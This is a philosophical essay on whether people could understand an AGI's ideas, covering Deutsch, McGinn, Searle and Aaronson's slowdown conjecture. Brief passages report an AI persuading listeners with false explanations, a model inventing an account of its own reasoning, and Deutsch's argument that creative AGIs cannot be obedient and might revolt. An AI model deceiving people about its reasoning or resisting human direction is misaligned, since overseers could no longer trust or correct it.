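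A conversational partner needs goals as well as a way to exchange signals. Listeners understand a remark largely by working out what the speaker is trying to achieve, just as they understand a cat's behavior by knowing that it wants the mouse. Rule 110, a Turing-complete cellular automaton, has no goals for a listener to work out unless someone has encoded a program that pursues one.

A partner also needs a model of the person it is talking to. To suggest how little a superintelligence could tell adults, Yampolskiy gives the example of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and hears about a seed and an egg, but not DNA. The example also shows how much the parent has to know about the child, including which words she understands and how much detail she wants. Without such knowledge, a universal machine could print every step of its calculation without helping the person understand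 it.

Finally, the partner needs a reason to answer and to answer truthfully. A chess engine has a goal and evaluates its opponent's possible moves, but it isn't designed to explain its own. Chatbots reply because their developers trained them to. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could use its knowledge of a listener to make a false explanation more convincing.

A dog meets all three requirements to some degree. It wants a walk, it can tell whether its owner is in the mood for one, and it fetches the lead because that often gets it a walk. These abilities don't depend on whether its brain is universal, and they allow a good deal of communication. But they would not let the dog learn what a mortgage is, because it would need to understand an explanation.

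## Whether humans and AGIs could grasp the same explanations

Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations separates people from dogs, and that any AGI would have it too. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", beings that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood. If he is right, a person and an AGI could share ideas without tracing each other's computation step by step, because both think by making explanations.

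He defines an explanation as an account of what exists, how it behaves and why. A good explanation is hard to vary without spoiling it. The ancient Greeks explained winter by saying that the harvest goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is away in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in other gods with other griefs and explain winter equally well. The modern explanation, that the Earth spins on an axis tilted by about 23 degrees, is much harder to change in this way. Unlike the myth, it also implies that Australia has winter in July.

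### The hardware half

Deutsch gave Patel two reasons why an AGI could not have ideas that people could not understand, one about hardware and one about software. The hardware reason is that brains are Turing-complete and technology can extend their speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to speed up their own thinking. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) therefore calls it a fallacy to think that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. He points out that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying.

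Deutsch argues that an AGI would not need the special hardware of a human brain to have human thoughts and feelings. Even if humans need a particular part of the brain to feel love, he says, that part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job. A person born without the capacity for love could have the device fitted and would then feel it. The same would apply to a part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight.

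This claim is about what is possible in principle, and Patel doubted that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily. Adding memory to a brain is harder than adding it to a computer, which engineers designed to accept more, and the brain's existing connections to the outside world are slow. Speech carries roughly 40 bits of information a second, so conveying one gigabyte would take more than six years of continuous talking. The brain implants that let paralysed people speak through a computer read signals from the brain, which is a different problem from giving it more working memory. AGIs might therefore benefit from faster chips decades before people could, even if Deutsch is right about what both could eventually achieve.

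### The software half

A computer that can run any program may still have no good ones. Deutsch stressed this himself in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch said that a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language but doesn't come with the languages built in, and that the hard part is creating the knowledge needed to write the program. So he also needs a reason to think that people can acquire the programs that matter.

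Deutsch argues that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, a view he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In his 2019 essay, he applies it to our distant ancestors learning to make fire. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to work out what each action is for. Most first guesses will be wrong, so the child must be able to find fault with them and think of new ones. Deutsch thinks Bayesian updating cannot explain this, because it only uses evidence to adjust the learner's confidence in hypotheses the learner already has. He concludes that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way.

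Deutsch also argues from prehistory that people had brains capable of science long before they did any. For hundreds of thousands of years their technology hardly changed, which he blames on cultures that punished new ideas so effectively that hardly anyone had them. If he is right about the brains, then even thousands of generations of failure to understand something is poor evidence that people never could. But the later success of science doesn't rule out a limit further on.

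David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* argues that there is no stable halfway stage at which a being can explain some things but not others. The argument relies on what Deutsch calls the jump to universality. Roman numerals need a new symbol every time the numbers get much bigger, whereas the ten digits of the modern system can express every whole number. A small change in the rules removed the limit. Deutsch thinks something similar happened when our ancestors became able to explain things.

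Mathematicians can prove that ten digits are enough to write any whole number because they have an exact definition of a whole number. Nobody has an exact definition of an explanation, let alone a proof that human thought could reach every explanation. Deutsch admits that there is no satisfactory theory of how creativity works. The software half of the argument is therefore a conjecture, while the hardware half rests on a theorem and a claim about brains.

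### A universal computer that cannot explain

As Deutsch told Walker, the chip in a modern washing machine is a universal computer. Manufacturers use such chips because programming a general-purpose chip is cheaper than designing a special circuit for washing clothes. The chip does not produce explanations, and a faster clock and more memory would not change that.

A program can learn and still be unable to form certain ideas. Suppose a laptop runs a program that looks for patterns in numbers but can only fit straight lines. Given the first four squares, 1, 4, 9 and 16, the program finds the best line, 5x − 5, which gives 0, 5, 10 and 15. It then predicts 495 for the hundredth square, which is actually 10,000. More speed, memory or data would not help, because no straight line fits the squares. The laptop could run a program that fits curves, but the line-fitting program will never write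 one.

Deutsch needs the software half because people must be unlike the line-fitting program. If human thinking were confined to some families of ideas, the brain's Turing completeness would make no difference to what people could understand by thinking. He also needs the hardware half, because a mind that could in principle invent any explanation would be no use in a brain that could not run it.

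Deutsch doesn't think anyone knows how to write a program that can create explanations. In his essay *Creative blocks*, he argues that programmers cannot specify what distinguishes human brains in the way they specify everything else a program does. A specification for a chess program can list the legal moves and define a win. But nobody could list in advance the acceptable outputs of a physicist asked to solve an open problem. As Deutsch pointed out to Pinker, the physicist may return a year later with a solution, without one, or with an argument that the problem is insoluble.

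### Apes and cats

The astronomer Martin Rees doubts that human understanding is the highest possible. As Deutsch summarised his view for Patel, apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics but people can, so extraterrestrials may comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that people couldn't, even with any amount of extra hardware. The idea is natural for anyone who thinks understanding comes in levels, with people one level above apes, because it would be odd if the levels stopped at people.

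Deutsch rejects the idea that understanding rises by degrees from apes to people and could rise again to AGIs. On his account, apes don't explain anything at all, so they differ from people in lacking an ability, rather than in understanding slightly less physics. That difference gives no reason to expect a further step above people.

Patel challenged this with the example of a cat that opens a door. The cat has never seen another cat do it, but it climbs onto a counter and jumps onto the handle, apparently trying out a theory. Patel suggested that if the cat's creativity is limited, people's might be too. Deutsch replied that genes can encode sophisticated programs that work in surroundings the animal has never encountered. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has never seen that arrangement of trees, and another wolf in the same place would do much the same. He added that telling a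 frightening story round a campfire takes far less sophisticated programming than chasing a rabbit, but no wolf can do it.

Animal research gives Deutsch some support. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube, which many people took for a flash of insight. In 2016 researchers reported that wild-caught crows of the same species routinely bend twigs when making tools, so Betty may have been applying an ordinary crow habit to wire. But Deutsch also told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse in order to get out. Dogs can learn to walk away from food to get round the end of a fence, which looks very much like using that concept. He could attribute this to genes too. Since nobody knows how much genes can encode, he could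 explain almost any animal behaviour that way, so the animal evidence can do little to confirm or refute his view.

### People who cannot read a form

If people are universal explainers, almost everyone should be able to understand whatever the cleverest physicist understands. Patel asked about the 21 to 24 per cent of American adults who scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. He said they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and wondered whether they could learn quantum computing.

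Deutsch said that some people do have brain damage or other defects severe enough to prevent them from following quantum computing, but that a group as large as a quarter of the population must be held back by software. He gave the example of his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives, who had to flee to a foreign country, soon learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He said that someone who has grown up thinking in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would need to learn much more than vocabulary to follow quantum computing, and compared this to joining another culture.

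The survey fits this answer better than Patel's description suggested. According to the US government's 1993 report on it, many people at the lowest level could total a deposit slip. A quarter of the people at that level were immigrants who might have been just learning English, nearly two thirds had not finished high school, and about a fifth had trouble seeing print.

Patel's evidence from twins is harder to answer. He said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Skull size also correlates with IQ, at about 0.3. He thought differences in hardware explained this much more simply than matching choices by people who had never met. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can control for only a few of the possible causes. He suggested that IQ might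 depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that this treatment might depend on some aspect of appearance, which identical twins share. Patel objected that the trait would have to be obvious enough for parents in different families to react to it, yet unknown to every researcher. Deutsch said that parents take in a great deal about their children without being aware of it.

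The hidden trait Deutsch suggested is possible, but he had no evidence for it, and his argument doesn't need it. Twin correlations help explain why people in a population differ, but they don't measure the most that any of them could achieve. Height is strongly heritable too, yet South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier. Average IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change. Deutsch could accept that genes make some people quicker and give them better memories, because his theory allows differences in speed and memory. He could also accept that some differences are in inborn software, since he told Patel that software can be genetic and still be changeable.

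That concession means some people might need many times longer than others to learn the same thing, perhaps longer than a lifetime. His appeal to motivation creates a different problem, because if anyone who fails to learn something can be said not to have wanted it enough, no failure could count against the theory.

### Cognitive closure

Several philosophers and linguists think there are things human minds can never understand. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond human understanding. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks people must have limits of the same kind. A child can learn a language from a few years of scattered remarks because inborn structure rules out most of the alternatives,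 and that same structure also limits what people can understand.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion from his theory of how people learn concepts. Suppose that "flurg" means "green or square". To learn the word, a person has to guess that meaning and test it, and making the guess requires already having the concepts green and square. If all learning works like this, people can only combine concepts that they started with, and they can never grasp anything that cannot be built from those.

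In a 1989 paper, the philosopher Colin McGinn gave this condition its usual name, cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. McGinn believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people can look for it in only two ways. Introspection reveals experiences but nothing about the brain. Observing the brain reveals cells and signals, and theories that explain these never need to mention experience. McGinn concludes that people will never find the property, although a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

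In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch treats all such claims as appeals to the supernatural. He argues that if extra speed and memory could not make up for the supposed disability, part of the world would be inexplicable to us, and we might as well explain winter with gods. The charge is unfair to McGinn, who insists the missing property is an ordinary part of nature. Rats cannot grasp prime numbers, but that doesn't make prime numbers supernatural. Deutsch would say that rats are a poor model for people because they explain nothing, but that reply assumes the all-or-nothing view that McGinn disputes.

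He has a better reply to Fodor, although he does not put it in these terms. A small fixed stock of parts need not limit what someone can build with them. Every program on a laptop, including ones that nobody has written yet, is a combination of a few dozen kinds of elementary instruction. Whether Fodor's theory of learning limits thought depends on whether the concepts people are born with can be combined as freely as that, or are more like straight lines, which can never add up to a curve. Fodor's argument doesn't settle which.

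The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals for another reason. A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand questions about them, let alone the answers. People are puzzled by consciousness, which suggests that they have at least some of the concepts they need. This is encouraging but not decisive, because a question can be much easier to understand than its answer. The argument also doesn't apply to questions that nobody has thought of.

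### What could count as evidence

Nobody could give an example of a concept that humans cannot have, because anyone who described it properly would have it. Deutsch agreed with Patel that no experiment could prove his view wrong, and he doesn't claim to have proved it. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, he denies ever saying that Popper proves AI cannot be superintelligent.

Deutsch asks his opponents to explain why some particular thing should be impossible to understand. He told Patel that without such an explanation, a person could cast doubt on anything, for example by suggesting that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and would recite a prepared script for the next few minutes. Mathematicians do have such an explanation in one area, because they can prove that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning that no proof settles them either way. Deutsch thinks that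 even this would not put the laws of physics beyond understanding. If a law contained an undecidable function, physicists could write the function as f(x) and study its properties, although they could not calculate its values and would make fewer predictions.

Vague worries that people may not be clever enough fail his test, but McGinn passes it because he says what the two routes are and why neither leads to the answer. Critics can examine the steps of his argument, and he may be wrong about the routes, since scientists have often formed concepts that no one could have drawn directly from observation. The demand also applies to Deutsch, who does not explain how people create explanations in a way that would show why they can reach all of them.

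Deutsch's remarks on AGI make it unlikely that anyone could be certain whether people can grasp every idea. He writes that without running an AGI, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. If people are the same kind of thinker, nobody can prove that they will never grasp a particular idea. But this doesn't show that they can grasp every idea, since a program can fail to reach an idea even if nobody could have proved beforehand that it would.

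Some evidence could still change the odds. The line-fitting program's errors on the four squares are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which is a regular pattern. A program that could examine its own errors might detect from this pattern that it was missing something, without being able to identify what. Scientists would be in a similar position if every theory in their field failed in the same regular way for centuries.

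An outside observer could learn more about the limits of human minds, as people have learned about the limits of rats. An AGI that had studied human minds might predict which of its ideas no human student could learn. Teachers could then try to teach those ideas to many people, along with other ideas that take just as long to state, and give them plenty of time, paper and practice. If the students learned everything except the listed ideas, that would count heavily against Deutsch's view. If they learned the listed ideas too, the case for closure would be weaker. Neither result would be conclusive, because a failed lesson may only mean that the explanation was bad.

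### Whether augmentation settles the matter

Deutsch often answers doubts about human limits by proposing that people use extra equipment. But if a person can understand something with the equipment, it doesn't obviously follow that they could have understood it without the equipment.

In the easiest cases, people who use an external aid to reach a result still come to understand it themselves. *The Beginning of Infinity* repeats a remark attributed to Einstein, that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. A mathematician may need ten pages of working because the steps are too many to hold in memory, but can usually see afterwards why the result is true and explain the main idea to someone else without the pages.

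Equipment can also carry out reasoning without anyone coming to understand it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book for answering Chinese messages. His replies satisfy the people outside, but he has no idea what any of the messages mean. Many philosophers answer that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man still knows no Chinese. Somebody who ran an AGI's reasoning on an implant and read off the answers might understand that reasoning no better than the man understands the messages.

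Deutsch imagines rewiring an ape's brain to run a human mind. He doesn't think the brain's smaller memory would prevent this, since people use only a fraction of what they know at any one time. Nobody has tested this, but some children who have had a whole cerebral hemisphere removed have gone on to talk, read and hold jobs, so a human mind does not seem to need a complete human brain. After the operation, the ape might learn quantum mechanics, but few people would conclude that apes could have understood it all along. Deutsch himself says that the surgeon would have created a person inside deficient hardware, which he thinks would be highly immoral.

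The same reasoning applies to people. If someone could grasp an AGI's idea only after surgeons had rewritten much of their brain, that would be evidence about the new mind, not the old one. Deutsch therefore needs the equipment to add only speed and memory and leave the explaining to the person. His device for love or mathematical insight seems to go further, because it would supply the missing ability ready-made.

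One way to test whether an idea is within ordinary human reach would be to have an augmented person teach it to people without augmentation. If a pupil came to understand it, even slowly, the idea would be within reach. If every pupil failed and every augmented person succeeded, people as they are now would have met a limit, although their descendants might not share it. Growing up is a milder change than augmentation. A five-year-old cannot follow calculus, but people don't say that calculus is beyond that child, because the adult who later learns it is the same person. How much someone can change before the comparison with growing up no longer holds is partly a question about personal identity, which computer science does not answer.

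### Language models and the quantum-gravity test

Deutsch has long held that today's AI is a different kind of thing from AGI. In a talk that Siskin summarised in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that as a computer program AI is the opposite of AGI. His usual example is chess, where programmers since 1948 have improved their programs by confining the search ever more narrowly to moves likely to win. He expects that an AGI could learn chess too, but that it could also give up winning mid-game to try something more interesting, or refuse to play. Designers of chess programs remove the possibility of such ideas.

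He told Walker that he would not want to lose ChatGPT over somebody's belief that it was going to kill everyone, and that he saw no sign of AGI being achieved.

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke on stage at the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters. Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* recounts that he named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book when asked, and that his host then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch by video from Oxford. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. The model could also tell "its story of how it did it", including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose that one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if…* reports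 that Deutsch agreed this would settle whether the model was AGI.

David Deutsch said that people know other people are general intelligences by "telling their story", in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He described human thinking as primarily choosing motivations, in contrast to mechanically turning "prompts into output".

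Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. This matters if AGI is defined by its range of skills, but Deutsch regards the ability to explain as all or nothing, so for him one deep and original explanation would be enough. A more serious difficulty is that language models are very good at writing stories, so a model could give a convincing account of why it chose a problem even if the account had nothing to do with how it worked. Checking the account would require evidence from inside the model or from a record of its work, and Altman's version of the test mentions neither.

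The test also seems to conflict with Deutsch's 2019 argument that developers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, because no fixed test could capture an ability to choose one's own objectives. A company could make quantum gravity such an objective. But he also said that people would probably know an AGI when they saw one, and his answer to Altman may have meant only that.

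The programme of the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* series lists a discussion with him on 30 July 2026 entitled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence". That autumn, AI systems proved several famous theorems. By the standard he accepted in Berlin, the proofs alone would probably not have persuaded him, because mathematicians had posed the problems long before. He had made choosing one's own problems part of that standard well before the proofs appeared, although critics may suspect him of changing it in response to them.

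### AGIs as people

Deutsch uses the word "people" for anything that can create explanations, whatever it is made of, so he concludes that AGIs would be people and should have full human rights. Building one that could not help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child unable to choose a path in life. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he writes that treating AGIs like other programs would amount to "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny". He thinks programming a running AGI would be a form of education, in which the programmer would have to argue with it, not simply issue instructions.

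He thinks this is also the safe course. He told Walker that if AI ever brought disaster, the most likely cause would be a slave revolt by AGIs forced to work for people. Very few children grow up to be a serious danger to society, and he would raise AGIs the same way, as members of a society that tolerates criticism.

Pinker asked why a powerful computer should mind being a slave. He argued that a system's intelligence is separate from its goals, so engineers could build one that solved hard problems without wanting freedom. Deutsch replied that a creative system cannot also be obedient, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas a problem will need. In 1900 no one would have guessed that the properties of uranium would help supply electricity in 2000, and a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that a creative machine would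 need unrestricted ideas, but did not see why it would need unrestricted goals. Deutsch said that the machine would have to choose between lines of research, such as steam or solar power, and so would need values that it could change.

Deutsch's example supports Pinker's view at least as well as his own. A machine could switch from steam to solar power because solar looked more promising, while keeping the fixed aim of producing cheap electricity. Deutsch also needs to show that any fixed aim eventually brings inquiry to a dead end. He believes it does, but the history of electricity doesn't establish this.

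Pinker then suggested that a machine might solve every kind of problem and still have "no one home" to feel anything. Many philosophers think that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. On that view, a dog counts morally even though it can't explain anything, and an AGI without feelings might not count, however good its explanations. Deutsch replied that the human brain only computes. In *Star Trek*, the android Data gains emotions from a special chip, but the chip could contain only more of the same kind of circuitry Data already has. Deutsch thinks AGIs would inevitably have feelings, because generality includes them.

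Even if feeling is a kind of computation, an AGI might create explanations without it, because two programs can give the same answers by very different methods. Some theories of consciousness deny that feeling is a kind of computation. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, even while it simulated a whole human brain. If Tononi is right, an AGI on such a computer could understand everything that people understand, and restricting its thoughts would cause it no suffering.

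## Whether slowing an AI down would make it understandable

Scott Aaronson reaches much the same conclusion as Deutsch, but without relying on a theory of explanation. He argues from computability theory and assumes that people have as much time as they need.

### The ceiling on computing power

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson accepts that superintelligent machines are compatible with the laws of physics, but he has "real trouble with" the idea that people could no more comprehend them than dogs, fish or snails can comprehend people. He compares this idea to a natural mistake about computers. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower. A newcomer who learns that Turing machines can do things that finite automata can't might instead expect some other kind of machine to be as far beyond Turing machines. A human who thought 10,000 times faster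 than the rest of us would be impressive, but we could still understand a history made by such minds "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

Aaronson wrote the post in 2008, when he guessed that human-level AI was many centuries away. That now looks far too long, but his argument doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

The ceiling on computing power comes from physics, because mathematics alone does not set one. In 1939 Turing described a machine that can consult an "oracle", a device that supplies answers no Turing machine can compute. If the oracle answers every halting question about ordinary machines, the machine still can't solve the halting problem for machines like itself. A stronger oracle could solve that problem, but machines using it would have their own unsolvable halting problem, and so on without end. Aaronson's comparison therefore assumes that nobody can build an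 oracle, which is what the physical version of the Church-Turing thesis implies.

### A constant for every AI

Aaronson's best-known statement of the idea is a comment on his own blog, replying to the blogger Alexander Kruel, who asked on 26 May 2012 whether an AI could quickly improve itself far beyond human level. Aaronson saw no mathematical barrier, since even simple programs can rewrite themselves and simulate much more complicated programs. But his "strong guess", based essentially on the Church-Turing thesis, was that no AI could be as far beyond people as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. He conjectured that each physically possible AI has its own slowdown factor, k, and that a person of reasonable intelligence could understand the AI "perfectly well" once it ran k times slower. He added, with a smiley, that k might be something like 10²⁰.

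The table shows how long a person would need to follow an AI at the two speeds Aaronson mentions.

| The AI thinks for | Time needed if k = 10,000 | Time needed if k = 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 10 microseconds | 3,200 years |
| 1 second | 2 hours 47 minutes | 3.2 trillion years |
| 1 day | 27 years | 270,000 trillion years |
| 1 year | 10,000 years | 100 million trillion years |

At k = 10²⁰, following one second of the AI's thought would take about 230 times the age of the universe (roughly 13.8 billion years). Someone who watched for eighty years would see 25 picoseconds of thinking.

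Aaronson didn't say how he chose 10²⁰, but it is a realistic figure for someone who traces every operation. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, does 10²⁰ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would be 10²⁰ times slower. Physics may allow a much larger factor. In the same comment, Aaronson estimates that physics limits computation to about 10⁴³ elementary quantum operations a second, and he knows of no fundamental reason why an AI couldn't keep upgrading its hardware towards such limits.

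The conjecture allows a different slowdown factor k for each AI. An AI that doubled its speed every year would double its k every year, so no single value of k would be enough for all future systems. The conjecture also sets no upper limit on k, so no experiment could refute it. If people failed to understand an AI slowed by a factor of 10²⁰, a factor of 10²¹ might still be enough.

In an essay for philosophers, Aaronson argues that most problems of interest are computable and that the real question is which ones are feasible to compute. His conjecture about k does not address feasibility, so it supports premise 5 only if k is small.

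### Dogs that do calculus

The Church-Turing thesis implies that a person could simulate the AI, but Aaronson's conjecture is that a person could understand it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noticed the difference in 2013, when a commenter quoted the conjecture under his post about *Tiling Agents*, AI systems that build successors with the same goals. Yudkowsky agreed that superintelligences are Turing machines and that the AI might have to be slowed by a factor of 10²⁰. But he thought the same argument might seem to show that a dog can understand integral calculus, since a well-trained, very fast, immortal dog could simulate Mathematica, a program that does integral calculus. He did not accuse Aaronson of confusing simulation with understanding, because he wasn't sure what Aaronson had meant.

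Writers on superintelligence had used dogs to make similar points for twenty years. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. In *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1997) suggested how dogs might perform at genius level. Starting from something close to premises 1 and 2, he argued that a human fast enough and running the right program could be a superintelligence.

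His recipe for dogs starts with twenty poodles. Over a few months, trainers teach them the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and paw presses as output. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer, where the virtual dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape. The tape carries the instructions, so the dogs needn't remember them. Bored dogs make mistakes, but all twenty are unlikely to get bored at once, so the system takes the most common answer and gives any dog that disagrees a virtual electric shock.

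Yudkowsky replied the same evening, in *Re: Genius dogs*, that the program would be superintelligent, rather than the human, dog, robot or computer carrying out its operations. The Mathematica example is a problem for premise 4 for the same reason. Twenty poodles could work out an integral perfectly without any of them knowing what an integral is.

A defender of the conjecture can answer that people have something dogs lack, such as the ability to create explanations that Deutsch describes. That may be true, but the dogs in the example can also run any program, so Turing completeness would not explain why people could understand the AI. The conjecture would then be no better supported than Deutsch's view that people can grasp every explanation.

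### The Chinese room

Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he was wrong "for much the same reason as Searle". In Searle's thought experiment, a man in a room answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Searle had been thinking of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a restaurant customer orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the customer ate the hamburger, a good program answers no, although the story doesn't say whether he did.

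Searle imagined doing such a program's work himself, in Chinese. His answers about a story might be as good as a native speaker's, but he would not know that it had a hamburger in it. He would understand the same story in English. Speed doesn't explain the difference, since he could take as long as he liked over the Chinese version.

Searle concluded that no machine understands anything merely because it runs a program. To the systems reply, that the man and his rule book together understand Chinese, he answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say that his head would then hold a second mind, which would know about the hamburger even though the English speaker would not.

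Both outcomes count against premise 4. Suppose a person simulates an AGI with a pencil and notebook. If Searle is right, no one understands the AGI's thoughts through the simulation. If the systems reply is right, the AGI understands them but the person does not.

Someone watching an AI in slow motion would have some advantages over Searle's man, who has only the symbols and isn't trying to learn what they mean. The watcher could stop the machine, change one part of the input, run it again and compare the results. After enough experiments, the watcher might find that a certain pattern appears whenever the input mentions food. Slow motion would provide excellent evidence about how the AI works, but a person would still have to make sense of it, and no theorem guarantees that they could.

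The slowdown a person needs also depends on what they are trying to follow. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs roughly 350 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would take about 11,000 years to work out a single token. They would then know every number that contributed to it, but probably not why the model produced it. Someone who read only the model's finished paragraph might understand it with no slowdown.

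### Working memory

Slowing an AI down gives a person more time but no more working memory, the small amount of information that someone can keep in mind and use at once. Paper helps with storage, but storage is not the only difficulty. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked adults to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on several others. For example, how much people preferred fresh cakes to frozen ones might depend on the flavour and the icing. The graphs displayed all the information, so nobody had to memorise it. Accuracy fell from three interacting factors to four, and with five people did no better than chance.

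People often get around this limit by treating several things as one. A driver, for example, thinks about speed rather than distance and time separately. Algebra goes further by letting people reason about things they cannot picture. The online discussion *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* considers whether there are parts of reality that no brain state would count as understanding. One of its examples is 16-dimensional space, which nobody can reliably manipulate in their head.

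Suppose a box is 4 units wide in every direction, with a ball of radius 1 in each corner and another ball in the middle that just touches all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the middle ball's radius in n dimensions is √n − 1. In two dimensions, where the box is a square and the balls are discs, that is about 0.41. In 16 dimensions it is 3, but the walls are only 2 units from the centre, so the middle ball sticks out of the box. No one can picture this, but a student who knows Pythagoras' theorem can derive the result in one line, explain it to someone else and work out that the ball first reaches the walls in nine dimensions.

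This suggests that working memory limits understanding only where no such shortcut exists. An AI's decision might depend on a thousand weak signals that affect one another and do not fall into a few natural groups. A person could calculate their combined effect on paper, one pair of numbers at a time, without ever understanding how the signals interact. Adding hardware to the brain might help the person understand this, but slowing the AI down would not.

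### Explanation as compression

People seldom need to trace a search to understand what it found, which helps the five-step argument. For example, someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn needs 23 divisions to find that 83 divides it, but someone who is told that the factors are 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. There is also a short explanation of why 8,051 has these factors. It is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always factors into the sum and the difference of the numbers being squared, in this case 90 + 7 and 90 − 7.

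The saving is much greater with larger numbers. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core. That is on the order of 10²⁰ elementary operations, so retracing them at one a second would take trillions of years. Checking the result means multiplying two 125-digit numbers, which takes 15,625 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding. A patient person could do this with a pencil in a few days. The check doesn't show how the researchers found the factors, but their method is short enough to explain in a textbook chapter.

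The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who helped found the theory of description length, summed up this view of understanding as "comprehension is compression". An explanation is a short description that lets someone recover what they want to know about something much longer, such as a search or a table of observations. Johannes Kepler's laws, for example, replaced long tables of planetary positions with ellipses that a few numbers describe.

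A useful explanation has to be quick to unpack as well as short. An AGI's program might be far shorter than the record of its thoughts, but "run this program" would describe those thoughts completely and explain nothing. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure of unpacking time called logical depth, which is roughly how long an object's shortest programs take to produce it.

The length of an explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 130 pages long, including a companion paper, but a reader without the right training would need years of study first. A participant in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, an online discussion, suggests that a teacher might be able to explain a nuclear bomb to someone from the sixteenth century. The pupil would have to learn that matter consists of atoms, that some heavy atoms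 split when a neutron hits them, and that each split releases energy and more neutrons. Physicists took decades to discover this, but a pupil could learn the outline in a few lessons. On this view, a superintelligence's inventions could greatly surprise people but still be understandable with teaching.

The participant also notes that this would not help anyone predict the outcome of a war between sixteenth-century Britain and the modern United States. An army that first meets a weapon on the battlefield gains little from being able to learn how it works. The defence therefore applies to ideas that an AI has already had and is willing to explain.

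Recognising a good answer can be much easier than finding one. In a 2006 blog post on why he believes that P and NP differ, Aaronson wrote that if they were equal, everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart. Listeners can enjoy and even analyse music they could never have written. An AGI could likewise be vastly better than people at finding ideas and still be within their understanding.

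### Truths with no short explanation

Some truths have no short proof. Suppose that, in some formal system that covers basic arithmetic and proves nothing false, every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most 10ⁿ symbols. A program could then find out whether any given machine halts by writing down the statement "this machine halts" and checking every possible proof up to the maximum length. If the machine halts, a record of its run supplies a proof, so a short enough proof must exist and the program will find it. If the program finds none, the machine never halts. But no program can solve the halting problem, so the supposed limit cannot hold. The same reasoning rules out any other limit that a program could calculate.

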